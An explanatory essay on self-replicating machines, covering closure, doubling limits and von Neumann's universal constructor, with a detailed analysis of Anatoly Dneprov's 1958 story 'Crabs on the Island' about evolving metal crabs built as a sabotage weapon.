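# Self-replicating machines from von Neumann's constructor to robots and AI agents, with Dneprov's crab island

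## What counts as a self-replicating machine

A self-replicating machine produces a working copy of itself that can also replicate. Engineers have proposed such machines for mining the Moon, and researchers have built very simple ones to study how life might have begun. The word "machine" is used loosely, because the same literature covers patterns on a grid, computer programs and, recently, clumps of living cells. "Self-replicator" is the general term for all of them.

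*Rise of the Self-Replicators* (Taylor and Dorin, 2020) traces the idea of self-replicating machines to the late 1600s, when philosophers were arguing over René Descartes's view that animals are machines. The French writer Bernard de Fontenelle objected in 1683 that a male and a female dog left together will eventually produce a third dog, but two watches will never produce a third watch. After Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, Samuel Butler and others began to write about machines that might breed and improve over the generations. The mathematician John von Neumann developed a theory of self-replicating machines in the late 1940s, and the first working replicators, in hardware and in software, followed in the 1950s. In 1958 the Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov published "Crabs on the Island", a story about metal crabs that build more metal crabs.

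### How much the surroundings do

The word "self" in "self-replicating machine" is misleading. Taylor and Dorin point out that no system is truly self-reproducing, since a copy always comes from an interaction between a structure and suitable surroundings. The geneticist Lionel Penrose and his son Roger, a physicist, built the first known physical replicators in 1957 and included this condition in their ground rules. According to Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), the Penroses judged a structure by what it does after someone has placed it in a suitable environment. Everything a replicator needs but does not make can be called the supplied environment, including ready parts, power, guides, instructions and other machines.

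The supplied environment does much more of the copying in some cases than in others. W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave the example of a yawn, which replicates readily in a room full of people. The yawn contributes almost nothing, because the people already have the jaws, lungs and disposition to yawn. A growing crystal contributes a little more, because it provides a surface on which dissolved molecules settle into the same arrangement as those beneath them. A sheet of paper on a photocopier contributes a pattern, and the copier, blank paper, electricity and operator do the rest. Taylor and Dorin raise a similar complaint about an electronic circuit that Norbert Wiener, another cyberneticist, described in 1961. The circuit could imitate the behaviour of a second circuit, but that behaviour played no active part in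 its own copying.

A bacterium takes in simple nutrients, builds its own membranes and enzymes from them, and carries the plan for this in its DNA. It still needs food, water and a tolerable temperature. A factory is an awkward intermediate case, because it may make thousands of complicated things without being able to make another factory.

Replication is trivial when the environment does almost all of the copying. The Replicating Systems Concepts Team (1982), which studied self-replicating lunar factories for NASA, gives a good example in *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory*. In a long row of industrial robots, all but the first lack a fuse, and they are otherwise complete. The first robot takes a fuse from a conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbour, which starts working and can do the same for the next one. There are now two working robots instead of one, so in some sense the first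 has reproduced, but practically all the complexity was already in the row of robots. The team compared this with a virus that injects its DNA into a bacterium, whose own machinery then makes the new viruses.

At the far end of the scale, the team put an imaginary machine that could copy itself out of a hot gas containing equal amounts of every isotope, with no help from its surroundings beyond matter and energy. The team saw a continuum between that machine and the fuse robots, and suggested measuring a replicator's place on it by the length of the shortest program that can carry out the copying. By this measure, people are somewhere in the middle. A 100 kg body, treated as a random assortment of atoms, would take about 10²⁸ bits to describe. Human chromosomes hold about 10¹⁰, and the Earth's highly ordered environment makes up the difference. These numbers are very rough, but the trade-off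 behind them is solid, and Taylor and Dorin state it too. A replicator can be simple if its environment provides most of what copying requires, as with the fuse robots, which are useless away from their belt, but it has to be complicated to manage in many different environments.

### A row of cells that copies anything

Trivial replication is easiest to see in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that are each in one of a few states. At each step, a single rule updates all the cells together, based only on neighbouring cells. (Von Neumann's universal constructor, which can build any machine whose plan it receives, is built on such a grid.) The smallest useful example is a single row of cells that are each either on or off. A cell will be on at the next step if exactly one of its two neighbours is on now, and off otherwise.

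Here is the row at five successive steps, with # for on and a dot for off. Cells beyond the edges are off.

```
step 0   . . . . # . # # . . . .
step 1   . . . # . . # # # . . .
step 2   . . # . # # # . # # . .
step 3   . # . . # . # . # # # .
step 4   # . # # . . . . # . # #
```

The sixth cell from the left has both neighbours on at step 0, so it is off at step 1. The fourth cell has one neighbour on at step 0, so it turns on. By step 4 the starting pattern (one cell on, one off, two on) has become two separate copies of itself, and by step 12 there are four.

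Any other arrangement of on and off cells would multiply under this rule in the same way, once the copies had moved clear of each other. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (Sayama and Nehaniv, 2024) discusses the family of rules that includes this one, and attributes the copying to the "physics" of the space rather than to anything the pattern does. The paper compares this kind of copying against a test that the mathematician Edward F. Moore proposed in 1962, which counts a pattern as self-replicating if, for any number, the grid at some point holds at least that many copies. The row above passes, so counting copies is too weak a test.

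Sayama and Nehaniv describe two stricter criteria. Christopher Langton, the founder of artificial life as a research field, required a replicator to copy a set of instructions blindly to its offspring and also to follow them when building it. These coded instructions are the machine's description. Von Neumann required a replicator to be capable of changes that its offspring inherit, a criterion that concerns evolution. A machine can meet one criterion without meeting the other.

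### Copying, evolving, manufacturing

Taylor and Dorin sort replicators by what they can do besides copying. A standard-replicator only makes faithful copies. An evo-replicator makes copies that sometimes differ from the parent and pass on their differences, so natural selection can act on them. A maker-replicator can manufacture other goods as well as copies of itself, which is why people interested in mining and industry care about it. A machine can be both an evo-replicator and a maker-replicator, and von Neumann had that combination in mind. But most people who work on maker-replicators want to avoid evolution, because designers may lose control of a machine that develops abilities they did not plan.

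A machine that replicates will not necessarily evolve. Sayama and Nehaniv list five requirements for Darwinian evolution: offspring inherit traits, they can differ from their parents, some inherited traits help their bearers to leave more offspring, individuals do not last for ever, and space and resources are limited. The fuse robots do not meet the inheritance requirement. If the first robot has a bent arm, its neighbour does not inherit it, because somebody had already built the neighbour elsewhere. Fuse robots would therefore not become better adapted as their number grew.

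Whether a thing copies itself is a separate question from whether its copies inherit its changes. A photocopied sheet does none of the copying, but a smudge on it will appear on every copy, and on every copy of those copies, so the sheet has heritable variation. Selection would begin if the smudge affected how often people copied the sheet.

The designer also has some control over what a machine's copies inherit. The Replicating Systems Concepts Team noted that a machine might alter its own program during its working life and then pass on either the altered version or only the version it received. If it passes on only the original, nothing it has learned reaches the next generation. Copying errors could still occur, and many would produce a machine that does not work.

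The terminology is not settled. Sayama and Nehaniv reserve "replication" for exact copying and "reproduction" for copying with heritable variation, while Taylor and Dorin use the two words interchangeably.

### Closure, and the five missing parts

Closure is the degree to which a replicator can make its own parts from materials it gathers itself. Taylor and Dorin distinguish three kinds. A machine has production closure if it can make all its parts, material closure if it can collect all the raw materials for its offspring from its surroundings, and energy closure if it can get all its energy there.

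Suppose a machine consists of 100 types of part and can make 95 of them. It cannot complete a single copy without the other five, so it depends on whoever supplies them for every copy. If the supplier leaves 1,000 sets of the five parts and goes away, the machines can make 1,000 more machines before they have to stop, however much ore and sunlight is left.

Studies of manufacturing in space have produced similar figures. The Replicating Systems Concepts Team cited estimates that 90 to 96 per cent closure was attainable in particular (non-replicating) applications, and reported that the remaining parts were nicknamed "vitamin parts". Freitas and Merkle compare them to vitamin C, which people have to eat although most other vertebrates make their own. The usual vitamin parts include ball bearings and microchips. Microchips are the main example because producing a few ounces of them takes many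 tons of equipment. Closure of 96 per cent would cut the cargo sent to the Moon by a factor of 25, but the machines would still depend on their owners for the other 4 per cent.

Adding machines to make the last five parts may still leave parts that the system cannot make, because the new machines have parts of their own. If they contain only one type of part that the system cannot already make, the number of missing types falls from five to one and will probably reach zero. If they contain five, the number has not fallen, and it may not fall in the next round either. According to the Replicating Systems Concepts Team, the list of parts stays finite only if making each part requires, on average, less than one new part. The system must also make enough of every part, and make them fast enough.

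Nobody has found a reason in principle why full closure should be impossible. Freitas and Merkle say that Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, where construction began in 1918, came close to it in making cars. The complex turned ore, coal, limestone and rubber from Ford's own mines, quarries and plantations into finished cars. To replicate itself, though, it would have had to build a second River Rouge, including the furnaces and the internal railway. Freitas and Merkle's better example is all the factories in the United States, which together do produce more factories. These factories rely on people, but Freitas and Merkle count a manufacturing economy that produces all its own structure as self-replicating whether people or computers run it. That definition is reasonable, but it is less useful for the question of control, since a factory system that needs workers stops when they walk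 out.

A machine with full closure would still need matter and energy from its surroundings, but it would collect them itself.

### Doubling, and what ends it

Doubling time is how long a population of replicators takes to double while its supplies last. Ten doublings turn one machine into 1,024, and twenty turn it into more than a million.

Doubling also makes growth end abruptly. Going from 512 machines to 1,024 uses 512 sets of parts, one more than all the earlier doublings combined, so a stock that is still half full after nine doublings will be empty after the tenth. Space can run out too. The Replicating Systems Concepts Team cited a geometrical argument that units packed together on a flat surface can double only about as many times as each unit has sides. After that, the units in the middle have no free edge to build on, and growth continues only around the rim. The team thought that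 a good layout of transport channels could postpone this, at least until the surroundings set a limit. Taylor and Dorin point out that any closed environment can support only a limited number of machines, and that machines able to move somewhere new can escape this limit for a while.

### Five questions

Wooden blocks, lunar factories and computer programs have little in common to look at. They become comparable when one asks the same things about each:

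1. Who or what supplies the parts?
2. Who or what supplies the energy?
3. Where is the description: inside the replicator, in its surroundings, or with a person?
4. Do the copies inherit changes?
5. What stops the process?

The fuse robots' manufacturer supplied their parts, and an outside source supplies their power. The manufacturer's drawings contain the description of a robot, and the robots carry only a program for finding a fuse and plugging it in. A change in one robot does not pass to the next. The process stops at the end of the row, or sooner if the belt runs out of fuses.

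## Dneprov's "Crabs on the Island" (1958, in English 1968)

"Crabs on the Island" is a Soviet short story about an engineer who releases a self-replicating machine on a desert island and waits for it to evolve into a better weapon. Anatoly Mitskevich (1919–1975) wrote it under the name Anatoly Dneprov. He was a physicist at an institute of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, according to Larque Press (2018), and much of his fiction is about cybernetics. His crabs depend on their surroundings much less than the fuse robots do, because they find their own metal, run on sunlight and make all their own parts. Nobody can stop them by holding back a fuse.

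### What happens on the island

In Dneprov's *Crabs on the Island*, the narrator, a lieutenant named Bud, lands on an island near the equator with a military engineer called Cookling. The island is at most two miles across, and a schooner will fetch them in twenty days. They bring ten crates. The first holds a tent, food, water and tools, and the second holds a luggage barrow. The next seven are full of iron, copper and zinc ingots. The men spend three days leaving these in heaps around the island. The tenth crate holds a metal crab with a small parabolic mirror on its back. The crab weighs about ten pounds (4.5 kg), or at most three kilograms in Donka Stankova's 1985 Bulgarian translation, *Раци плъзват из острова*.

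The crab follows the sun, takes in sea water for its battery and walks to a heap of metal. By the next morning there are two crabs, and by evening there are eight. Each one cuts the ingots with an electric arc, feeds the pieces into a mouth that is also a workshop, and assembles the finished parts on a platform under its body.

Cookling explains over dinner that the crabs are for sabotage. Once in enemy territory, they would turn tanks, guns and aircraft into more crabs. He expects 64 the next day, 512 the day after, and more than ten million within ten days, though at that rate there would be over a billion by then. Bud asks what will happen when the crabs have eaten all the enemy's metal and come looking for more. Cookling answers that a code could switch them off at the border, but he never uses one.

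On the fifth day two crabs fight over a piece of zinc. The winner cuts up the loser and builds a new crab out of it. Cookling is pleased, because he wants competition to improve the design so that he doesn't have to draw the improvements himself. After the ingots run out, the crabs wander about with full batteries, bumping into one another. Cookling throws them four bars of cobalt. He has built them so that even a trace of cobalt removes their restraint towards each other, and fighting soon spreads to the whole island.

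The first winners are small, quick crabs with large mirrors and no batteries. They stop moving at sunset, and bigger, slower crabs eat them. The men have hidden their tins of food in the sea, but long-legged crabs wade in and open them. Crabs also take the metal rings from the tent and the buttons from the men's clothes.

Then they start to follow Cookling, though they ignore Bud. A crab taller than a man picks Cookling up by the neck and lifts him towards its mouth. Bud climbs on its back and finally sees that Cookling's metal false teeth are attracting the crabs. Bud smashes the mirror, but a spark from the crab kills Cookling before it drops him. The schooner arrives some days later. When the captain asks whether to load the huge machine lying on the beach, Bud tells him there is no need.

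Online summaries often get the story's details wrong. The crabs are after Cookling's false teeth, and Dneprov prepares this ending by having him show a mouthful of them on the first day. Schlock Value's *“Crabs Take Over the Island” by Anatoly Dnieprov* (2021), an otherwise careful review, describes the teeth as fillings. The crabs are a weapon and never leave the island, but other summaries describe them as construction robots that spread beyond it.

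### The two dates

The magazine *Znanie-Sila* ("Knowledge Is Power") published the story in Russian in 1958. It first appeared in English in 1968, as "Crabs on the Island" in *The Molecular Café*, an anthology from the Moscow publisher Mir, and as "The Island of the Crabs" in the June issue of *International Science Fiction*. *Russian Science Fiction, 1969*, an anthology that Robert Magidoff edited for New York University Press, used a third title, "Crabs Take Over the Island". Schlock Value dates the original to 1959, the year a Russian anthology reprinted it.

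Dneprov's story came out in 1958, a year after the Penroses built their replicating blocks and ten years before it appeared in English. By the time of the translation, machines that reproduce and evolve were common in fiction. Taylor (2023), in *An Afterword to Rise of the Self-Replicators*, lists Stanisław Lem's *The Invincible* (1964) and John Sladek's *The Reproductive System* (1968) among the main examples from the 1960s.

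### The story as an argument

Nobody on the island sets out an argument, but the plot contains one:

1. The crabs make every part of a crab, and they gather the materials and energy themselves.
2. Copies differ slightly from their parents and pass the differences on.
3. Metal is limited, so the crabs compete for it.
4. Cookling encourages them to fight, so the best fighters leave the most copies.
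5. He has no working way to stop them.

The surviving crabs will therefore be the ones best at getting metal from any source, including Cookling's mouth.

The crabs detect metal and go to it, and they do not distinguish a man's metal teeth from a tent ring, so this conclusion does not require them to be hostile. Bud briefly wonders whether they have evolved a hatred of people, but drops the idea because they leave him alone.

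Bud draws a milder moral. Lying on the beach, half dead from thirst, he reflects that clever people waste their minds on harming others, and that Cookling's invention could have been useful for mining. He thinks someone could steer the crabs' evolution towards that purpose, though the events of the story give him little reason to think so. In the Bulgarian translation he tells the captain there is no need to load the machine "for now", which suggests he has not given up on it.

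### How long the metal lasts

Dneprov does not give the weight of the metal. Two tonnes would be about 285 kg a crate, which several sailors could just about drag ashore. If every crab weighs ten pounds and consists entirely of metal from the crates, with none wasted, two tonnes would make about 440 crabs.

Eight doublings turn one crab into 256. The 255 new crabs use 1,157 kg of metal, leaving 843 kg, enough for 185 more. A ninth doubling would need 256 more, so the metal runs out partway through it, whatever the doubling time. The metal lasts just under three days if the crabs double every eight hours, as Cookling's do, and between eight and nine months if they double once a month.

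One metal may run out before the others. If a crab is one-tenth zinc but the cargo is only one-twentieth zinc, there is enough zinc for 220 crabs, and half the cargo is left when the zinc runs out. Dneprov seems to have thought of this, since the first fight is over zinc.

The same arithmetic shows that Cookling's estimates are too high. After four days he reckons there are more than 4,000 crabs, because he has multiplied by eight every day without checking the supply. At ten pounds each, they would weigh over 18 tonnes, so each of the seven crates would have held more than 2.6 tonnes. No sailor could have carried a crate that heavy through waist-deep water, and two men with a luggage barrow could hardly have spread the whole load around the island in three days.

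Once the ingots are gone, fighting only moves the same two tonnes of metal from one crab to another, so the winners can grow only if there are fewer of them. Ten crabs of 200 kg each would use up all the metal, and the story ends with only a few giants running about.

### Could a crab make a crab?

In theory, the crabs have full production closure. They even make their own solar cells, from silicon they get by heating sand with an electric arc. Their material closure is weaker, because the iron, copper and zinc arrive in crates as refined ingots, and the first crab could not have built another without them. This matters less for a weapon, since an enemy country has plenty of refined metal.

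The story's engineering is optimistic. Arc furnaces do make silicon from sand, but they need carbon to remove the oxygen, and the silicon they produce is much too impure for a solar cell.

Energy is a bigger problem. If making a crab means melting 4.5 kg of iron once, it takes about 5.6 million joules. A mirror 25 cm across collects about 50 watts in full sun, and the best solar cells of the late 1950s turned roughly a tenth of the light into electricity. One copy would therefore take about 320 hours of full sun, or forty days at eight hours a day. When the schooner came back after twenty days, the first crab would have been halfway through its first copy.

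A crab that cut and bent its metal would need less energy than one that melted it, and solar cells have improved since. So the calculation casts doubt on how fast the crabs multiply more than on the story's logic. Crabs that multiplied more slowly would still run out of metal in the ninth doubling and have to compete for it.

### Better crabs or broken ones

A crab checks the copy it is building against its own body, using a comparison device rather than a stored plan of itself. Each crab is therefore a copy of the previous copy, and errors build up. Bud objects that a crab unlike the original may be unable to reproduce. Cookling replies that the successful crabs will cut up the failures and reuse the metal.

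He is right that failed copies waste little when other crabs can reuse their metal, but enough copies still have to work. Suppose that a crab has 1,000 features that must all be right, and that it gets each one wrong one time in a thousand. About 37 per cent of its copies will be sound, so the line can continue if each crab makes three copies before another crab eats it. If it gets each feature wrong one time in a hundred, only about one copy in 23,000 will be sound, and the crabs will die out without evolving.

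Another drawback of copying from the body is that it copies damage, so a crab with a bent leg would produce crabs with bent legs. A machine that builds from a stored description, like von Neumann's universal constructor, avoids this because a dent in the machine does not change the description.

Early experience with software was also discouraging. In 1960 the American engineer Fred Stahl ran a self-copying program whose copies could mutate. Taylor reports that the last survivor could not copy itself.

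Dneprov's crabs are remarkably lucky by comparison, acquiring electrified shells, wading legs and enormous mouths within about three weeks. Twenty days at three doublings a day allow only about sixty generations, and few random changes to a working machine improve it. Some improvement is believable, especially in simple traits such as size or leg length, because a crab with longer legs would reach more tins. An electrified shell is much less believable because it requires several changes that work together.

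### Who starts the war

The shortage of metal makes the crabs compete, but it doesn't cause the general war. After the ingots run out, the crabs mostly wander around until Cookling gives them cobalt, deliberately removing a restraint he had built into them.

The restraint might have failed anyway. Two crabs had already fought over zinc, and once the ingots were gone, only crabs that attacked their neighbours could go on making copies. If their copies inherited the willingness to attack, attackers would become more common. Cookling's cobalt speeds this up, so we cannot tell from the story how peaceful crabs would have fared under a more careful engineer.

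The war also fails to give Cookling the weapon he wanted. He hoped for simpler, faster and more mobile crabs, and he frowns at the slow giants, which would be useless for sabotage. The fighting selects for crabs that win fights on that beach, regardless of what the Admiralty needs. Edward Moore had seen this kind of risk when he proposed self-replicating machines for industry in 1956. Taylor and Dorin note that he advised against letting the machines evolve, in case they took on undesirable characteristics.

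### Stopping the crabs

Bud discovers that a crab soon stops moving if he breaks its mirror. This works even on the giant that seizes Cookling. One morning he breaks at least 150 mirrors, but other crabs immediately cut up the disabled ones and build new crabs from them. The supply of metal limits the number of crabs, and breaking mirrors doesn't remove any metal from the beach.

He also asks Cookling what the crabs' weakest point is. Cookling says it used to be the mirror or the battery, but now he would have to study them again. Cookling's knowledge of the original design has gone out of date in less than three weeks.

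The switch-off code would probably have had the same problem. If a copying error could damage the code receiver, a few crabs would keep running after the code was sent. Sending it would shut down the others and leave the metal to those few. Cookling would need a receiver that copying errors could not disable, but he deliberately built the crabs to copy themselves inexactly.

### Does the island contain them?

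The sea confines the crabs throughout the story. They can wade but never swim, and they need sunlight, which fades with depth. Their best chance of leaving is the schooner, which has metal on board and whose captain offers to load one of them. The sea would not stop that crab from leaving, but it stays on the beach because Bud says to leave it there.

Cookling chose the island only for a test. He means to release the crabs in an enemy country, where they could use everything made of metal. If that country had two billion tonnes of metal, a billion times as much as the island, using it up would take only thirty more doublings, or ten days at Cookling's rate. Real crabs would be much slower, because they need energy and because those in the middle of a crowd would have to walk a long way to find metal. Even so, the island is safe mainly because it has so little metal.

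### Earlier machines that reproduce

Most of the story's ideas already existed. In 1833 the German inventor John Adolphus Etzler proposed machines that would build more machines and free people from work. Taylor reports that Etzler's financial plans assumed the number of machines would grow tenfold every year, and that he did not consider whether the raw materials would last. In Dneprov's story, the crabs use up their raw materials before the schooner returns.

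Samuel Butler took up the question of control in "Darwin Among the Machines" (1863). Taylor and Dorin (2018) explain in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* that Butler expected machines to succeed us but treat us kindly, because they would still need people to feed them, repair them and produce their offspring. He also considered that they might one day reproduce without us. Dneprov's crabs already do, so Butler's reason for expecting kindness does not apply to them.

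The economist Alfred Marshall came even closer to Cookling's plan in a talk at Cambridge in about 1867. He imagined a machine that makes others like itself, with slight accidental differences, so that the ones best able to find fuel stay active longest. This is natural selection among machines, almost exactly as Cookling describes it. Dneprov is very unlikely to have known about the talk, which was not published until 1994.

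In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), robots do most of the work of making robots, but they depend on a secret formula that the factory's founder wrote down. When the robots rebel and surround the factory, the people inside have only the formula to bargain with. Taylor and Dorin write that Čapek is the only one of the early authors they discuss who deals at any length with human control over machine reproduction. Withholding a formula would not stop Dneprov's crabs, because they copy their own bodies and need no written instructions.

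Even the foraging had a precedent in "The Mechanical Mice" (1941), in which a "Robot Mother" sends out small machines to collect the materials it needs to reproduce.

Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" (1953) has the plot most like Dneprov's. Near the end of a long war between East and West, Western forces build killer robots that can repair and manufacture themselves. The robots become too dangerous for their designers to approach, and they eventually start to design their own offspring. Dneprov's crabs never design anything and change only through copying errors and fights. His story therefore illustrates natural selection better, and it is arguably more worrying because the machines become dangerous without becoming intelligent.

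By then scientists were also speculating about such machines. Taylor and Dorin cite Moore, as well as the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse and George R. Price, who both wrote about them in 1957. Price, a chemist by training, later became known for his work on the mathematics of natural selection.

### Soviet cybernetics and von Neumann

The story appeared as cybernetics was gaining acceptance in the Soviet Union. In the early 1950s the press had denounced the field as a bourgeois pseudoscience. Three Soviet scientists defended it in a leading philosophy journal in 1955, and a Russian translation of Wiener's *Cybernetics* came out in 1958, the same year as the story.

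In 1961 the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov gave a lecture in Moscow called "Automata and Life". He asked whether machines could reproduce themselves, and whether this could lead, through progressive evolution, to machines much better than the originals. He also asked whether they could have emotions or set themselves tasks that their designers had not given them. Kolmogorov saw no limit in principle to studying life, including human consciousness, in cybernetic terms. Cookling had asked the first two questions in Dneprov's story three years earlier. The general excitement about cybernetics is enough to explain the overlap, so the lecture is not evidence that the story influenced Kolmogorov.

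There seems to be no direct evidence that Dneprov knew von Neumann's work, but he could have come across it in English. Von Neumann published an outline in 1951, and *Scientific American* ran articles about his ideas in 1955 and 1956. The outline was not translated into Russian until 1960.

The story itself is slight evidence that Dneprov did not draw on von Neumann's design. Cookling says he got the idea from lathes, which make parts for other lathes. His crabs copy themselves by inspection, without the coded description central to von Neumann's design. Dneprov may have heard that someone had proved self-replicating machines possible, but the crabs give no sign that he had studied how such machines would work.

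### Who read it

The story reached a fair number of American readers. Author Wars' *The Island of the Crabs* lists a 1970 reprint in a Random House anthology of science fiction from socialist countries. An American school textbook, *Science Fact/Fiction*, included it in 1974. One commenter on Schlock Value's review says he still owns the copy he used in his last year of high school, in 1979, another remembers reading the story at school, and a third links to an animated film of it.

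There is much less evidence that the story influenced researchers. Taylor and Dorin do not cite it in their 2018 history, and Taylor does not list it among examples from the 1960s. These omissions prove little, because Taylor and Dorin searched mainly in English and focused on earlier work.

Lem is the writer Dneprov most plausibly influenced. In *Summa Technologiae* (1964) he discussed a different story by Dneprov, "The Game", in which a stadium full of people act out a computer program. In the same year he published *The Invincible*, about machines that have fought and evolved on an abandoned planet. Lem may well have read about the crabs too, although this is a guess. If he did, he changed the result by having swarms of tiny machines defeat the large ones.

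## Von Neumann's universal constructor

John von Neumann asked how a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself, or more complicated. The lathes that inspired Cookling's crabs are more complicated than any part they make, and a factory is usually more complicated than its products. Von Neumann noticed that this looks like a general rule. A machine seems to need a complete plan of what it builds as well as the equipment to carry out the plan, so machines that build machines ought to get simpler with every generation. Living things, however, have offspring as complicated as themselves, and some lines have become far more complicated over long stretches of evolution.

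He explained his answer to a few friends in June 1948, and in September at the Hixon Symposium, a conference on the brain in Pasadena, California. That lecture appeared in 1951 as his *General and Logical Theory of Automata*. He went into more detail in five lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. In the autumn of 1952 he began a long manuscript, which he put aside about a year later and never finished. After von Neumann died in 1957, his colleague Arthur Burks corrected the manuscript, wrote a final chapter for it and published it with the Illinois lectures as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966). The recording of the lectures was so poor that some of their wording is Burks's.

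### Builder, copier and controller

Von Neumann imagined a machine floating among a huge supply of loose parts. It has three units:

- A, the constructor, builds any machine whose description it receives.
- B, the copier, makes a copy of any description.
- C, the controller, runs A and B in the right order.

Suppose that somebody writes a description of A + B + C and attaches it to the machine. In the 1948 version, reproduction then takes four steps:

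1. A reads the description and builds a second A + B + C.
2. B copies the description.
3. C attaches the copy to the new machine.
4. C cuts the new machine loose.

There are now two machines, each with its own description, and both can start again.

The idea for A came from Alan Turing, who showed in the 1930s that a single computing machine can do the work of any other if given a description of it. People call A a universal constructor because it can similarly build any machine from a description.

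Von Neumann argued that giving a machine a description of itself is not circular, because the work has a definite order. An engineer first designs A, B and C to handle any description, then writes the description of A + B + C and attaches it without changing the three units.

In the 1949 lectures the order is different. B uses up the original description and produces two copies. A uses up one of them while building, and the offspring gets the other. The parent is left with no description, so only one machine can reproduce at any time. Burks pointed out that B could fix this flaw by making three copies.

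### Reading and copying

Although A can build anything, the machine still needs B, because A could build the offspring's description only if that description included a description of itself. That inner description would need another inside it, and so on for ever.

In von Neumann's later grid version, a description takes up at least two cells for every cell of the machine, plus twelve. A machine of 1,000 cells therefore needs a description of at least 2,012 cells. If the description also has to cover itself, there are 3,012 cells to describe, which takes at least 6,036 cells. Each extension adds more cells to describe, so the regress never ends.

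Von Neumann solved this by using the same description in two ways. A reads it as instructions, and B copies it symbol by symbol without interpreting it. The description then has to cover only A, B and C. B can be small because copying a longer description takes more time but no extra equipment. The article *Go Forth* compares this to a construction crew with a blueprint and a photocopier. The blueprint doesn't have to contain a picture of itself, because the crew can put up the building and then leave a photocopy of the blueprint inside.

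The machine must both build from its description and copy it. Offspring without a copy could not reproduce, and copying alone would produce only more descriptions.

### Errors in the machine and errors in the description

The description can also include an extra device F, which plays no part in reproduction and could be anything, such as a drill. A machine consisting of A + B + C, with a description of A + B + C + F, will build an A + B + C + F. If F is a drill, the offspring has a drill that its parent lacked, although the parent's description already contained the plan for it.

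F matters because of what happens when something goes wrong. Von Neumann considered a random change to one element of the machine or its description:

| Where the change occurs | What happens |
|---|---|
| In A, B or C itself | The machine usually fails to reproduce properly |
| In the description of A, B or C | The offspring has the fault and is usually sterile |
| In the description of F | The offspring has a changed F, and so do its descendants |

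The changed description of F is an example of heritable variation. If an error in the description changes a 5 mm drill to a 6 mm drill, A builds the new drill and B copies the altered description. An error in A is much more dangerous. If A starts to misread one symbol, it will misread it everywhere in the description, and most of what it builds will be wrong.

If the parent's drill goes blunt, the offspring still gets a sharp one, because A never looks at the parent's drill.

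### The threshold of complexity

Von Neumann concluded that there is a threshold of complexity, which he called "complication". Machines below it can only build machines simpler than themselves, while machines above it can build ones at least as complicated as themselves, and sometimes more so. He thought the increase in complication could then become "explosive". In 1949 he guessed that a machine made from one or two dozen kinds of simple part would need millions of parts to reach the threshold, but he admitted that he had neither a good estimate nor a real definition of complication.

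The number depends heavily on what counts as a part. The fuse robots, for example, have to add only one part. The smallest grid versions of von Neumann's machine have fewer than 13,000 cells, including the description. A cell isn't comparable to a girder or a motor, so this count doesn't refute his guess, but it gives little support to a figure in the millions.

The row of on and off cells described earlier copies anything, and much smaller patterns than von Neumann's copy themselves from instructions, so the threshold is not a minimum size for copying either. His argument is more convincing about what happens above the threshold. Once a machine can build whatever its description specifies, its size no longer limits what its descendants can become.

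### Machines that inspect themselves

Von Neumann also considered doing without the description. A machine could examine another machine, list its parts and connections, and build a copy from the list. If it could copy any machine this way, it could presumably copy itself.

Von Neumann raised three objections to copying a machine by inspecting it directly. The first, from 1949, was practical. A description is a simple chain that a copier can follow from end to end, but a machine's parts connect in all directions, which makes it hard to keep track of the ones already listed. The later manuscript adds that inspection could disturb the machine, whereas a description is inert. To find out what a part does, the copier has to send it a signal, and in a working machine that signal may set off other parts and change them before the copier reaches them.

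His third objection was that copying a machine without a description would probably lead to a logical paradox of the kind that the French mathematician Jules Richard published in 1905. One such paradox starts with a numbered list of every phrase that defines a function giving 0 or 1 for each whole number. The phrase "the function whose value at *n* is the opposite of the value that function number *n* gives at *n*" seems to belong on the list, but the function it defines differs from every function there. Von Neumann didn't work out how this would apply to a machine.

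In the 1970s Richard Laing of the University of Michigan designed abstract machines that do reproduce by self-inspection. They are chains of simple parts that can slide along one another. One chain stays passive while another reads it, so the reading does not disturb it. This does not directly contradict von Neumann, who doubted that there was a way to copy every machine without its description, including machines that react to being probed. Laing only needed machines that he had designed to be readable. The worry about paradox was too pessimistic for such machines, since a machine can refer to itself without contradiction. As an example, Burks cites a paper by C. Y. Lee on a computing machine that prints its own code.

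A machine that copies itself by self-inspection needs no permanent description of itself. In some grid versions, that description is more than twenty times as long as the machine. Self-inspection also lets the machine pass on improvements it acquires during its working life, but it passes on wear and damage too. The inspector must also be able to reach every part. A machine with a sealed motor would have to open the motor or leave it out of the copy.

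### From floating parts to a grid

The 1948 machine, which Burks named the kinematic model, was to be made of parts that move, touch and join. Notes from the June lectures list eight kinds of part. Four produce or combine signals. The others are a rigid girder, a device that welds parts together, a device that cuts them apart, and a muscle that contracts to nothing when it receives a signal. The machine identifies a passing part by touching it with two contacts and testing it. If the part contracts, for example, it is a muscle. The description is a chain of girders in which an attached side piece stands for 1 and a gap stands for 0.

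Von Neumann had to judge how complex the machine's parts should be. If they are too complicated, they already do what the designer is trying to explain, leaving no problem to solve, but if they are as small as atoms, the designer gets stuck on the chemistry.

Claude Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, thought that this model would be tremendously difficult to work out in detail, because the designer has to track the movement of every part through space. The mathematician Stanisław Ulam suggested to von Neumann that he use a grid of cells, and von Neumann adopted the idea for his manuscript. Von Neumann's cellular automaton is an infinite grid of squares in which each cell's next state depends only on its own current state and those of its four nearest neighbours.

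On a grid, building a machine means changing the states of blank cells, so no parts have to float, collide or be welded together. But the machines can't move. To shift one a few cells, something would have to rebuild it in the new position, which von Neumann considered about as complicated as reproduction.

### Twenty-nine states

Each cell is in one of 29 states:

| Group | States | What the cells do |
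|---|---|---|
| Blank | 1 | Nothing, until a pulse arrives |
| Ordinary transmission | 8 | Carry pulses up, down, left or right |
| Special transmission | 8 | Do the same, with pulses of a second kind |
| Confluent | 4 | Combine, delay and split pulses |
| Sensitised | 8 | Turn, step by step, into one of the finished types |

Each transmission group has eight states because a cell can point in four directions and either carry a pulse or not. Confluent cells perform most of the logic. If two ordinary transmission cells point at a confluent cell, it fires only when both deliver a pulse at the same step. Von Neumann combined these cells to make everything a machine needs, including clocks, memory and wires that cross.

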